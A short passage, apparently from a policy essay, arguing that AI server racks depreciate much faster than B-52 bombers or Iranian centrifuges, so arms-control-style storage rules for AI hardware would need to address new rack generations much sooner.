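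AI racks become outdated much faster than bombers. The air force expects to fly its B-52s into the 2050s, so Russia had reason to worry that conversions could be reversed decades later. Operators typically depreciate AI racks over five or six years. A 15-year storage rule like Iran's would cover two or three generations of racks, and the stored switch trays would lose most of their military and commercial value well before it ended. Meanwhile, a government could gain more by buying new racks than by refitting old ones. The Iran agreement provided for a similar change by allowing limited production of two newer centrifuge types after eight years. An AI agreement would need rules for new racks much sooner, since NVIDIA's next design already has NVLink twice as fast as the GB200's.
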